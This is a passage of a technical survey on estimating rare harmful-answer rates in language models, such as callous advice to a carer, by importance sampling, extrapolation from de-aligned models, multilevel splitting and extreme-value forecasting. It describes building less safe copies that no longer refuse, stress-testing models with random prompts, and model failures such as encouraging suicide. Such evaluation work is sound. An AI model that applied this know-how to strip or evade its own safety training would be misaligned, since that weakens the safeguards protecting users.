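| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 4.7 | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 1.0 | 129% |

The proposal failed less often than the target on two of the requests and only slightly more often on the third, so it offered no advantage over sampling from the target directly. For the disinformation request, 1,024 answers sampled directly from the target would have contained about 27 equally weighted failures, which is better than the proposal's effective sample size of 5.9. For the illegal goods request, each run found about four failures, and one of them carried nearly all the weight.

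These results show that the saving of 10 to 20 times depends on the proposal. A well-tuned proposal might do better, and the failure rates here are high enough for direct sampling to work. An evaluator who applies the method to a new kind of question can't assume the same saving and should report the proposal's failure rate and the effective sample size alongside the estimate.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

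The most serious danger is that the proposal almost never produces one kind of bad answer that the target does produce. Suppose the target gives the carer an unacceptable answer once in 10,000 draws. A tenth of these answers are openly contemptuous, and nine tenths politely advise the carer to leave tonight without arranging any care. An evaluator steers the proposal towards contempt, so that it gives contemptuous answers half the time but the polite advice only once in 100,000 draws.

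In 99.5% of batches of 500 answers, the polite advice won't appear. If the contemptuous answers have equal weights, the estimate will then be about one in 100,000, a tenth of the true figure, with an apparent error of only 4.5% and an effective sample size of about 250. In the other 0.5% of batches, one polite answer will appear with a weight of 9, and the estimate will be about 180 times the true value. The average over all batches is correct, but an evaluator who runs one batch will almost certainly report an estimate that is much too low and looks precise.

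Checks on the weights cannot reveal this problem. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) explains that effective sample size and similar measures use only the weights, not where the samples lie. The 250 contemptuous answers in the example have perfectly even weights, which give no sign that another kind of failure exists.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found the same pattern in real models. They gave Qwen3-8B programming tasks rather than moral questions and treated insecure code as a failure. They counted the failures in large direct samples and checked what share of the failing programs also appeared in the proposal's output. On one task, the target failed 1.2 times in 10,000, and none of its failing programs appeared in the proposal's output. Two importance-sampling estimates were 1.3% and 1.6% of the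 true rate. The upper ends of their 95% intervals were only 2.0% and 2.6% of the true rate, so both intervals were narrow and far too low.

On another task where none of the target's failing programs turned up in the proposal's main batch, one estimate was 11 times too high because a single rare failure had a very large weight. On tasks where at least 90% of the target's failing programs also appeared in that batch, the estimates were between 0.7 and 1.55 times the true rate. Importance sampling worked well when the proposal failed in the same ways as the target, but the researchers could check this only by doing the direct sampling that the method is meant to replace.

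Changing the standard after sampling can create the same gap. Liu and colleagues tuned a proposal to make a small story-writing model produce very toxic stories, and the estimate was within 3.2% of the true rate. When they lowered the threshold to count milder stories too and reused the same samples, the new estimate was less than half the true rate, because the proposal had rarely produced the milder stories. An evaluator who decides to count polite abandonment as well as contempt should draw new answers instead of relabelling the old ones.

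Moral questions seem especially vulnerable to this problem. When a model complies with a request for a phishing email, the wording can vary, but most of the answers will be phishing emails. Bad advice to the carer might show contempt, invent a law, praise the carer's worst impulse or calmly recommend neglect. A proposal that makes one of these kinds of bad advice common may make the others rarer.

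The written standard lists different ways to fail, so the evaluator can build a proposal for each, divide the answers among them and calculate each weight using the average of the proposals' probabilities. This covers only the failures that someone thought of, so some direct sampling is still worthwhile. If importance sampling gives a rate of one in 100,000, then 30,000 direct answers should contain 0.3 failures on average, and three or more would be strong evidence that the estimate is too low. Adding a few direct answers to the batch would not be enough, because fifty would have less than a 0.5% chance of including the polite advice in the example.

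This danger is also a reason to treat the smallest published estimates with caution. Angell and colleagues estimated a probability of five in a trillion for Phi-4 on a request about gender. That may be roughly right for the kinds of harmful answer that the proposal gave, but if Phi-4 can give another kind that the proposal almost never gives, the true figure could be thousands of times higher.

### What happens to the judge's false alarms

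Importance sampling makes it much easier for people to review failures, because half of the answers in a batch of 500 may be real failures if the proposal is good.

It doesn't reduce the effect of a false alarm, though. Suppose the proposal gives acceptable answers half the time and the target almost always does. An acceptable answer then has a typical weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one, the estimate rises by 2 ÷ 500, or 0.004, which is 40 times the true failure probability of one in 10,000. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the judge has a 22% chance of making at least one such mistake among the 250 acceptable answers.

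People should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights first. A large weight means that the target is likely to give the answer relative to the proposal, so the answer may be an ordinary reply that the judge misread, or it may be the only example of a serious failure that the proposal rarely produces. Discarding every answer with an unusual weight could make the estimate look steadier while removing the most important answer.

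### Access to the model, and reasoning before the answer

The evaluator needs the target's probability for every token in an answer that the target didn't write. Activation steering also requires access to the model's internal numbers. Outside testers can get both for an openly available model such as Llama, but usually not for a model offered only through a website. Angell and colleagues suggest that future methods might need only the output probabilities and the ability to supply the beginning of an answer. For now, outsiders usually need the developer's cooperation to measure a closed model this way.

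The method is also untested on reasoning models. Angell and colleagues describe how it would work. The proposal writes both the reasoning and the answer, the judge may read only the answer, and the importance weight covers both:

w = P(reasoning and answer | c) ÷ Q(reasoning and answer | c).

The formula is correct, but reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. With the same 15% disagreement per token as before, the log weights for 5,000 tokens would have a standard deviation of about 10, and no realistic number of answers would produce a usable estimate. Steering only a short stretch of the reasoning would make the weights vary less. This would work if that stretch usually determined the advice, but a model might decide at any point in its reasoning that the father doesn't matter.

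Long conversations raise a similar difficulty. Angell and colleagues propose multiplying the weights for all of the model's replies and having a simulated user write the messages in between. The estimate would then depend on both the model and how realistically the simulated user behaves. A real carer who gets a cold first reply might argue, apologise or stop writing.

### Extending a line from the less safe model

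A less safe model can also be useful without any reweighting. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, create a series of models between the less safe version and the target, measure failures where they are common, and extend the trend to the target. They call the method Logit Path Extrapolation. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before the software converts the scores into probabilities. At every token, the method combines the two models' logits:

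combined logits = α × target's logits + (1 − α) × less safe model's logits.

This is the less safe model at α = 0 and the target at α = 1. It averages the two models' logits, whereas Angell and colleagues average their probabilities. Suppose an answer depends on a single choice between a callous token and a kind one, and the callous token has a 50% chance under the less safe model and a 0.01% chance under the target. At α = 0.5, averaging the probabilities gives the callous token a chance of about 25%, but averaging the logits gives about 1%.

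The path of combined logits has a helpful shape:

| α | Chance of the callous token |
|---|---|
| 0 (less safe model) | 50% |
| 0.25 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.75 | 0.1% |
| 1 (target) | 0.01% |

Each step of 0.25 divides the odds by ten, so the logarithm of the failure rate is close to a straight line, except at high rates, because a rate can't exceed 100%. An evaluator could measure rates of 9% and 1% with a few hundred answers, then extend the line to estimate a rate of 0.01%. A real answer depends on many tokens, so the mathematics doesn't guarantee a straight line, but Pernice and Aranguri found an approximately straight one in their experiments when the failure rate wasn't close to 100%.

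The researchers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The less safe version was a copy altered so that it no longer refused. They started near the target and moved towards the less safe version in steps of 0.05, drawing ten answers at each step, until at least half of the answers complied with the request. They then moved back towards the target, drawing up to 100 answers at each step, until they reached a step where no answer complied. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the rates and read off its value at α = 1.

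The fitted line is sensitive to small counts. Suppose the evaluator draws 100 answers each at α = 0.25 and α = 0.5, and finds nine failures in the first set and one in the second. The line gives a target rate of about 0.012%. One more failure at α = 0.5 would raise the estimate about eightfold, to 0.1%. Using more points helps, but the evaluator still has to extend the line well beyond the last point where failures appeared.

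### Ranking requests and estimating rates

Pernice and Aranguri report that their method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers, but this compares only how well the two methods ranked requests. They took the requests on which the target never complied in 100 answers and split them into those where it complied at least once in 100,000 answers and those where it never did. They measured how well each method's estimates separated the two groups using AUROC, the chance that a random request from the first group gets a higher estimate than a random request from the second, with ties counting as half.

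A high AUROC doesn't mean that the estimated rates are accurate. If every estimate were 1,000 times too high, the requests would still be ranked in the same order, so the AUROC wouldn't change. A developer can use AUROC to decide which requests to test further, but not to predict how often the model will give callous answers.

The comparison with importance sampling also has a weakness. Pernice and Aranguri found that their extrapolation method ranked requests better, but their version of importance sampling drew answers straight from the altered model, without the mixing, switching or tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights steady. It is unsurprising that an untuned proposal did badly, and the comparison doesn't show how extrapolation would compare with a tuned one.

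Reichherzer and colleagues provide better evidence about the rates themselves. Their related method, ALE, starts with versions of a model from before and after safety training. It reverses the effect of that training and continues in the same direction until failures become common. It uses all of its labelled answers, 1,024 in this test, at one point on this path rather than measuring several. A preliminary unlabelled sample helps to choose that point.

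ALE finds the slope of the line from token probabilities. For each failing answer, it calculates how quickly the logarithm of the answer's probability changes as α changes. The average over the failures equals the slope of the log failure rate at that α. ALE then uses this slope and the measured failure rate to extend a line to the target. The same batch also provides an importance-sampling estimate, so an evaluator can compare the two estimates without labeling more answers.

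In 37 of 41 cases, the extrapolated rate was within a factor of three of a direct count, at failure rates down to a few in 100,000. On the tasks where importance sampling missed most of the target's failing programs, extrapolation usually came much closer to the true rate. In the case where both importance-sampling estimates were below 2% of the true rate, the extrapolated rate was 1.31 times the true rate. But one extrapolated estimate was about an eighth of the true rate, and another was five times too high.

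These results are encouraging, but they come from one model and short pieces of code, where a parser or a test program can identify the failures. Safety training had also changed how often the failure occurred, so the researchers had a change they could reverse. We can't assume that reversing a model's general safety training would make it steadily and predictably more callous to a carer, since it might become more willing to help with fraud but remain kind.

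An evaluator choosing between these methods needs a score that measures errors in the estimated rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, argue that the score should treat relative errors similarly for common and rare failures, give a finite penalty to an estimate of zero, and allow underestimates to be penalized more than overestimates. They tested estimators on a different problem, the chance that a random input makes a small model output a particular token. Their method usually did best when the penalties for both kinds of error were similar, but another method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more.

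For advice to carers, evaluators should probably penalize underestimates more than overestimates. An overestimate leads to some unnecessary testing, but an underestimate may lead the developer to release a model that tells people to abandon their parents. Therefore, when importance sampling and extrapolation disagree, an evaluator should not report the lower figure just because its interval is narrower.

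## Reaching very rare answers in stages, and searching over prompts

Importance sampling depends on a second model that fails in the same ways as the target, and evaluators can seldom be sure they have one. *Multilevel splitting* needs no second model because the target generates every answer. The evaluator reaches the rare answers in stages, moving from ordinary replies to cool ones and then to cold ones, until some break the standard. The same method works on prompts, to estimate what share of users' questions would get a bad answer.

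### Six stages of one in ten

Splitting requires a score s(x) that grades how bad an answer is. Answers at or above a final threshold count as unacceptable, and the evaluator sets lower thresholds on the way up, L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₖ, where Lₖ is the final one. An answer can't reach a high threshold without passing the lower ones, so

p(c) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ Lₖ | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁).

Each factor can be large even when the product is tiny. In the adaptive version that Parulekar and Liu describe, the evaluator sets each threshold during the run so that a fixed share of the answers passes.

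For the carer's question, the evaluator might draw 1,000 answers and keep the 100 with the worst scores. The mildest score among those 100 becomes L₁, and the first factor is 0.1. The evaluator then copies the survivors until there are 1,000 answers again. Identical copies would add no information, so the evaluator cuts each one at a random token and has the target write a new ending. If the new version still scores at least L₁, it replaces the old one. After enough rounds, the answers are distributed roughly as if the evaluator had drawn them from the target and discarded everything below L₁. The worst 100 of the new thousand then set L₂, and so on. If the sixth threshold is the written standard, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

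The error grows slowly with the number of stages. With 1,000 independent answers per stage and a pass rate of 10%, each stage has a relative variance of 0.9 ÷ (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. Over six stages the variances add up to 0.054, which gives a relative error of √0.054, or about 23%. Six stages at 10% correspond to a failure rate of one in a million. At that rate, 6,000 direct answers would have a 99.4% chance of containing no failures, and matching the 23% error would take about 18.5 million direct answers.

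Real runs have larger errors because the answers in each later stage descend from only 100 survivors and resemble one another. If the thousand answers in each later stage carried as much information as 250 independent ones, the relative error would be about 43%. Extra rounds of rewriting make the answers less alike, but they require the target to write more text and the evaluator to score it.

Engineers use a version of this method, called subset simulation, to estimate how often structures fail. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to rare events in AI systems.

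### What the score has to do

A pass-or-fail label doesn't work for splitting, because it gives all the acceptable answers the same score and the evaluator can't tell which to keep. The score has to rise before an answer becomes unacceptable. For the carer, it might start at zero for a reply that looks after both people, rise if the reply brushes aside the user's exhaustion or treats the father as a nuisance, and rise further if it suggests leaving without naming anyone who could take over. The top of the scale has to match the written standard for an unacceptable answer. Otherwise the evaluator will estimate the probability of a different kind of answer, however precise the estimate is.

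The score also has to rise along the paths by which failures actually develop. Suppose the target gives the carer an unacceptable answer once in 10,000 draws. One in a hundred of these develops from a cold tone, and the rest are warm replies that suddenly cite a law that doesn't exist. The first 1,000 answers have about a 90% chance of containing no invented law, so the worst 100 will probably be the coldest. Later stages mostly rework those cold openings and may never return to the warm ones. If they don't, the final estimate will be near one in a million, a hundredth of the true rate, and the error won't show in the pass rates. As with importance sampling, a separate direct sample could expose the mistake.

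Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, argue that most bad behaviours, such as using a slur or trying to hack a website, either happen or don't, with no intermediate steps for a method to follow. They accept that a graded score can guide a method before any failure has appeared, but point out that someone has to design the score carefully for each behaviour. Moral advice probably includes both graded and all-or-nothing failures. Contempt comes in degrees, so a score can track it, but an invented law can appear in a single sentence of an otherwise kind reply.

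### Splitting answers while the model writes them

An evaluator can also split answers before they are complete. Liu and colleagues do this with Weighted Ensemble, a method borrowed from simulations of molecules. The target model generates many answers in parallel and pauses every few tokens. At each pause, the program sorts the unfinished answers into groups, copies those in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. Each unfinished answer has a weight, and the copying and dropping leave each group's total weight unchanged.

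In an invented run, 1,000 unfinished replies to the carer start with a weight of 0.001 each. After twenty tokens, 990 sound caring and 10 sound cold. The program gives each group 500 places, copying the cold replies to fill theirs. Each caring reply now has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 500 = 0.00198, and each cold one 0.01 ÷ 500 = 0.00002. If 50 of the 500 cold replies end up unacceptable and none of the caring ones do, the estimate is 50 × 0.00002, or one in 1,000. The relative error is about 34% if all cold openings are equally risky, compared with 100% for 1,000 direct answers. Most of the remaining error comes from having only 10 cold openings originally, and copying them can't reduce it.

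Coldness in the first twenty tokens is only a rough guide to how an answer will end. The ideal guide would be the probability that an answer with a given opening turns out unacceptable. Nobody knows this probability for every opening, since before the first token it is p(c) itself, but a program can learn to approximate it. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. Sequential Monte Carlo methods extend a population of unfinished answers, copying the promising ones and dropping others. Earlier versions for language models judged an opening by its own content or by the next few tokens. Zhao and colleagues try to make the openings at every point resemble the openings of answers that meet the condition at the end.

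The learned look-ahead function is called a *twist*. Write g for its value, with g = 1 before the first token and g equal to the judge's label (1 or 0) at the end. If the target writes the tokens, an unfinished answer gets the weight

g(opening now) ÷ g(opening at the last pause),

and the program copies unfinished answers in proportion to these weights. An opening that raises g from 0.001 to 0.1 has a weight of 100. The estimate of p(c) is the average weight at the first pause times the average at the second, and so on to the end. Along any one answer, the intermediate values of g cancel and leave only the judge's label. This is why a poor twist doesn't bias the estimate. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on learning twists for rare events, notes that any positive function will do.

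A poor twist can still make the estimate useless in practice. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tried a version without a trained twist, which evaluated each opening by writing two-token continuations. On ten token events with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling, and the researchers dropped it from their main comparison.

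*Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, August 2026) combines twists with rising thresholds. According to Xun and colleagues, the method trains the twist on answers with progressively higher scores from a classifier. Training can therefore begin before any answer fails outright, but only if the classifier gives meaningful scores to milder answers.

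### How well the staged methods work

Liu and colleagues tested Weighted Ensemble on children's stories rather than moral questions. A small model, TinyStories-33M, continued a story about a girl who finds a strange cabinet, and a continuation counted as a failure if a classifier rated it very toxic. Each method was run 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. The table gives toxic stories per 100,000. The first row is calculated from the reference rate.

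| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (expected) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.3 | 12.5% |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 1.67 | 3.7 | 10.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 5.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91.2% |
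| Weighted Ensemble, internal states first | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% |

The version in the last row grouped openings by the model's internal numbers at first, then switched to the toxicity score at the eighth pause. The researchers explain that a toxicity score has little to measure in the first few words, but the model's internal state may already contain signs of how the text will continue.

Only that version had a smaller spread than direct sampling, which would need about 2.2 times as many samples to match it. The average estimates look close to the reference rate of 1.24, but one run could easily be several times too high or too low. The reference rate is also uncertain because it comes from about 13 toxic stories in just over a million. The staged methods clearly helped in finding examples, since most of them found at least one failure in nearly every run.

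The same researchers also ran both staged methods on the three harmful requests they used to test importance sampling. Weighted Ensemble's average estimates were 14% to 26% away from the direct rates, but on the two requests that most often produced failures, its estimates varied at least as much as estimates from the same number of direct answers would have. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo's average estimates were 54% to 100% away, and it found no failures in any of its five runs on the request about illegal goods. A fairer test would use failures too rare for direct sampling, though the true rate is harder to know in those cases.

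Weighted Ensemble has a clear advantage over importance sampling: because the target writes all the text, the evaluator can change the standard afterwards and reuse the weighted answers. In the story test where a lower toxicity threshold spoiled the importance-sampling estimate, the Weighted Ensemble versions that used internal states stayed within about 3% of the rates measured directly at the new threshold. An evaluator who later decides to count insults to the carer as well as abandonment could probably reuse a run too. The estimate for a new kind of failure would still be imprecise if the run had mostly dropped the openings that lead to it.

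### Walking from one answer to another

The cut-and-rewrite step in splitting is a *Markov chain*, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses such chains without hard thresholds. It makes extreme answers more common by multiplying each answer's probability by e^(b × s(x)), where s(x) is the answer's score and b sets the strength and direction of the bias. Nobody can sample from the new distribution directly, because the total needed to rescale its probabilities is unknown.

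The chain gets round this by comparing only two answers at a time. It starts with one answer, cuts it at a random token and has the model write a new ending. If all answers have the same length, it accepts the new answer with probability

min(1, e^(b × (new score − old score))).

It therefore always accepts a higher-scoring answer when b is positive. With b = 1, it accepts an answer that scores two points lower about 14% of the time. Dorman and colleagues increased the bias in ten steps in each direction. They combined the samples with some direct ones using MBAR, which estimates the missing totals and weights the samples to recover probabilities under the original model.

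Their test did not involve morality or harm. TinyStories-8M, another small model for children's stories, continued a sentence about an animal in a forest. They scored each continuation with the automated readability index, which rises with the length of words and sentences. They also studied unusually probable and improbable continuations. With about 400 million tokens for each method, the chains estimated probabilities orders of magnitude below those of anything that appeared in 4.2 million direct samples.

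The researchers had no direct samples in the far tail to check these estimates against, so they compared results from half of each chain with results from the whole. In parts of the tail, the change was almost as large as the estimate itself. They concluded that those figures probably had the right order of magnitude but could still change substantially. Surprisingly, many of the stories that were hardest to read repeated a syllable dozens of times rather than being sophisticated, and the model gave some of them quite a high probability.

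For moral advice, the chain has the same weakness as splitting. Once it settles on contemptuous replies to the carer, it may take impractically long to reach replies that cite invented laws. Running several chains from different starting points can reveal this problem if their results disagree, but not if all of them miss the same kind of failure. Dorman and colleagues also say that a rare property whose score is usually zero needs a substitute score that varies smoothly. Their method uses only the model's text, not its internal numbers, but a tester must be able to supply the start of an answer for the model to continue.

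### When the prompt is the rare part

The methods so far search for rare answers to a fixed prompt. An evaluator may instead want to know how often a prompt drawn from some population produces a bad answer. With greedy decoding, each prompt has essentially one answer, so this frequency is the share of prompts whose answer is bad.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple form of this problem. Their models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. Each model read a random string and output the most likely next token. The strings came from eight distributions, such as random English words or "She screamed:" followed by fragments in capitals. The task was to estimate how often the model would output a chosen token. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion strings to get the true rates, then chose tokens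 with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

Two of their methods used importance sampling on the prompts. One raised the probability of words that pushed the model towards the chosen token, treating each position separately. The other used a Markov chain that replaced one token at a time, which let it find cases that depend on a combination of words, such as when the chosen token becomes likely only if the last two words match.

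The other two methods, called *activation extrapolation*, don't need to find a failing prompt. The simpler one measures how far the chosen token's score falls below the highest-scoring token's on ordinary strings, fits a bell curve to these gaps and uses it to estimate the chance that the gap disappears. The other splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different strings. It turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones and counts how many would produce the chosen token. This estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent as well as uncorrelated.

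Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both beat direct sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling doesn't work if no one can find an input that causes the failure. Their scoring rule penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which matters for safety. If the true rate is p and the estimate is q, the penalty is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, so an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. They adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, which an evaluator who didn't know the true rates couldn't do.

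These results are mainly of historical interest for moral advice. They concern single tokens from a four-layer model given strings of independent random words, whereas a carer asking about a dying parent writes coherent sentences and gets at least a paragraph in reply.

### RareTrap and the choice of prompts

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply subset simulation to prompts for current models. Their method, RareTrap, requires only sending prompts and reading the replies. They used it to look for replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly, which waste computing resources but are not moral failures.

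To work in stages, RareTrap needs prompts that it can change slightly. It draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and uses them to choose 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small surrogate model. A small change in the numbers gives the same prompt or a similar one. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most extreme replies. It then makes 900 new prompts by changing the numbers behind those 100, and repeats the process with a higher threshold.

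For example, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118 and finally the limit of 20,000. At each of the first three stages, 10% of the prompts reached the threshold, and about 335 of the 1,000 prompts in the last set reached the limit. The estimated probability of reaching the limit was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000, from 3,700 prompts. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%.

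The researchers also ran 40 tests on ten openly available models. In 16 tests, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts caused the behaviour, so the method stopped and reported a direct estimate. The abstract's claim that RareTrap can work with "as few as 200 evaluations" therefore applies only to failures that aren't rare. In four configurations, the average of five staged runs fell within the direct sample's 95% interval. Eshra and colleagues limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities they checked this way.

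A RareTrap estimate depends heavily on the population of prompts, which comes from the surrogate model. When NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 served as its own surrogate, 54.5% of prompts led to overlong replies. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, 0.93% did. Both figures can be correct because they describe different populations. Neither population resembles what people write, since nothing in the method makes the 40 tokens form a sentence. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. The researchers say their figures allow comparisons between models under the same conditions but don't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

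The length of a reply is also an unusually good severity score. It is very easy to measure, and a reply must pass 8,000 tokens before it can reach 20,000. But the researchers warn that ties between replies of equal length can bias the estimate. A seven-point scale for callousness would produce far more ties and would require a judge to read thousands of replies. An evaluator adapting RareTrap for carers would need a better score and a population of realistic messages, perhaps from consenting users or from a language model that imitates them.

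### Why a search doesn't give a rate

Many safety teams search for bad answers, a practice called red teaming. Suppose a team writes 10,000 versions of the carer's question, keeps reworking the most promising ones and gets 300 callous replies. That 3% rate mostly reflects how hard and how skilfully the team searched. Another week of work might raise it to 10% without any change in the model.

Suppose the team's best version of the prompt gets a callous reply half the time. If one carer in ten million writes something like it, it adds 0.00000005 to the average failure probability. If one in a thousand does, it adds 0.0005, ten thousand times as much. The search finds the same prompt in both cases, so finding it doesn't show how high the rate is. An unsuccessful search doesn't show that the rate is low either, because the bad prompts may be of a kind that nobody tried.

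Splitting and importance sampling also favour failures, but the evaluator records by how much, using the pass rate at each stage in splitting and the importance weights in importance sampling. The evaluator can use this record to recover the original failure rate. Most searches don't produce one. The simplest way to turn a search into an estimate is to use it to find prompts, then fix those prompts and draw new answers to them. The share of new answers that fail estimates each prompt's failure probability. To estimate how often users will get a bad answer, the evaluator also needs to know how often they send such prompts.

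Searching is still better for some purposes. A developer who wants to train a model not to abandon the carer's father needs examples, however rare they are. Searches can also find kinds of failure that the written standard doesn't cover. *WeirdChat*, published by the research organisation Transluce in July 2026, is a catalogue of unexpected AI behaviour that its researchers discovered automatically. Its entries include direct encouragement of suicide and false claims to have a physical body. Developers can use these entries to decide what to test for, but they need a sample to estimate how often each behaviour occurs.

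### How closely a sampler can imitate real failures

Xun and colleagues tested how well various methods can produce realistic examples of rare answers. For each of 20 real user prompts, they drew 50 million short replies from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. They used simple text rules to label the billion replies for seven behaviours, such as swearing, repeating a word or mentioning goblins. This gave them both true rates and genuine examples for the 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour they chose, which had rates between one in 100,000 and one in ten. The behaviours stand in for worse ones, and the prompts weren't moral questions.

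A good sampler has to produce the behaviour often and give examples that resemble the real ones. The researchers therefore measured whether each sampler covers the kinds of failure the original model gives and avoids kinds it almost never gives. Both measures compare the probabilities that the sampler and the original model assign to the same replies, using only replies that show the behaviour. No method both used little compute and matched the original model's failures closely. Writing a special system prompt took little compute, but the results stopped improving early. Further training on genuine failures worked best at large compute budgets, but those failures first had to be found by direct sampling.

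One prompt asked what "get sandbagged" means, and the model swore in about one reply in 18,000. Most of these genuine examples explained the phrase and happened to include a swear word. A sampler with the best system prompt swore at the user instead. A typical genuine reply was about 80 billion times less likely under that sampler than it should have been. The trained sampler came much closer, but building it took 3.7 million runs of the model. Using those runs to answer the prompt directly would produce about 200 replies with swearing, enough to estimate the rate to within about 7% without any sampler.

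A system prompt that asks for callous advice to carers could fail in the same way. Xun and colleagues found that samplers whose examples were closer to the real ones also gave more accurate importance-sampling estimates. Blending a sampler's word choices with the original model's improved every method they tried it on, which supports Angell and colleagues' decision to do the same.

For the two behaviours from WeirdChat, Xun and colleagues used longer replies and a language model as the judge. They estimated that Qwen3.5-0.8B encouraged suicide in 2.2 replies per 10,000 and claimed to have a body in 8.6 per 10,000. These rates may be very different for larger models and other prompts. Encouraging suicide is much closer to harmful moral advice than swearing is, but it was also harder to imitate. Every method did worse on these two behaviours than on the main tasks, partly because the measures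 add up over longer replies. Even when explicitly told to encourage suicide, the model never did so in as many as a tenth of its replies. At a rate of 2.2 in 10,000, about 45,000 direct answers would contain ten failures, so an evaluator who can generate that many should count the failures directly.

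## Forecasting from tested questions to millions of untested ones

An evaluator may measure the model's failure probability on 1,000 versions of the carer's question, but users may send a million versions after release. The highest failure probability among the million will almost certainly exceed the highest among the 1,000, because a larger set has more chances to include a wording that makes the model likely to fail. Jones and colleagues devised a way to forecast how much higher it will be, using only the highest failure probabilities in the test.

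### Prompts too rare for the test

*Worst-query risk* is the largest failure probability among a given number of prompts. It varies by chance from one set of prompts to another, so Jones and colleagues forecast Q(n), a fixed quantity close to it. Q(n) is the failure probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Among n independent prompts, the chance that at least one reaches Q(n) is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63% when n is large.

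If n is a million, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of containing a prompt that reaches Q(n), so the evaluator has to infer Q(n) from prompts that are much more common.

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics for this kind of problem. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century of records. Its central theorem is that if the largest value in a sample, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as the sample grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Roughly, the Fréchet family applies when extreme values are fairly common, the Weibull family when values have an upper limit, and the Gumbel family to many cases in between.

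Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. Drawing more prompts and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so they expected similar regularity. The analogy is a reason to try the Gumbel family, but it doesn't prove that the family fits.

### The Gumbel-tail method

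The method converts each failure probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p),

where the logarithms are natural. A failure probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, 0.01 has −1.53, 0.5 has 0.37 and 0.9 has 2.25. The score has no upper limit, so an evaluator can extend a line through the scores as far as they like without forecasting a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β,

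S(ψ) = 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β).

At high scores, ε is tiny and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of S is then close to −ψ/β + μ/β, which is a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero.

The evaluator takes the ten highest scores in the test and estimates S for each from its rank. By the standard rule, the estimated share is 1/1,001 for the highest of 1,000 scores and 10/1,001 for the tenth highest. Least-squares regression of log S on the scores then gives a and b.

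To extend the line to n prompts, write ψ(n) for the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Its share is 1/n by definition, so

−log n = aψ(n) + b, and therefore ψ(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a.

Converting back gives Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))). Jones and colleagues print the equation with the sign of b reversed, as log n − b in the brackets. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the correct form in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a later test of the method.

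Suppose that the top one in 100 versions of the carer's question has a failure probability of 0.001, and the top one in 1,000 has 0.01. For simplicity, the line here goes through these two points rather than ten scores, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −15.58. Between the points, −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in prompts also multiplies −log p by two thirds:

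| Number of prompts, n | −log p | Failure probability that one prompt in n reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1 million | 1.36 | 26% |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 67% |

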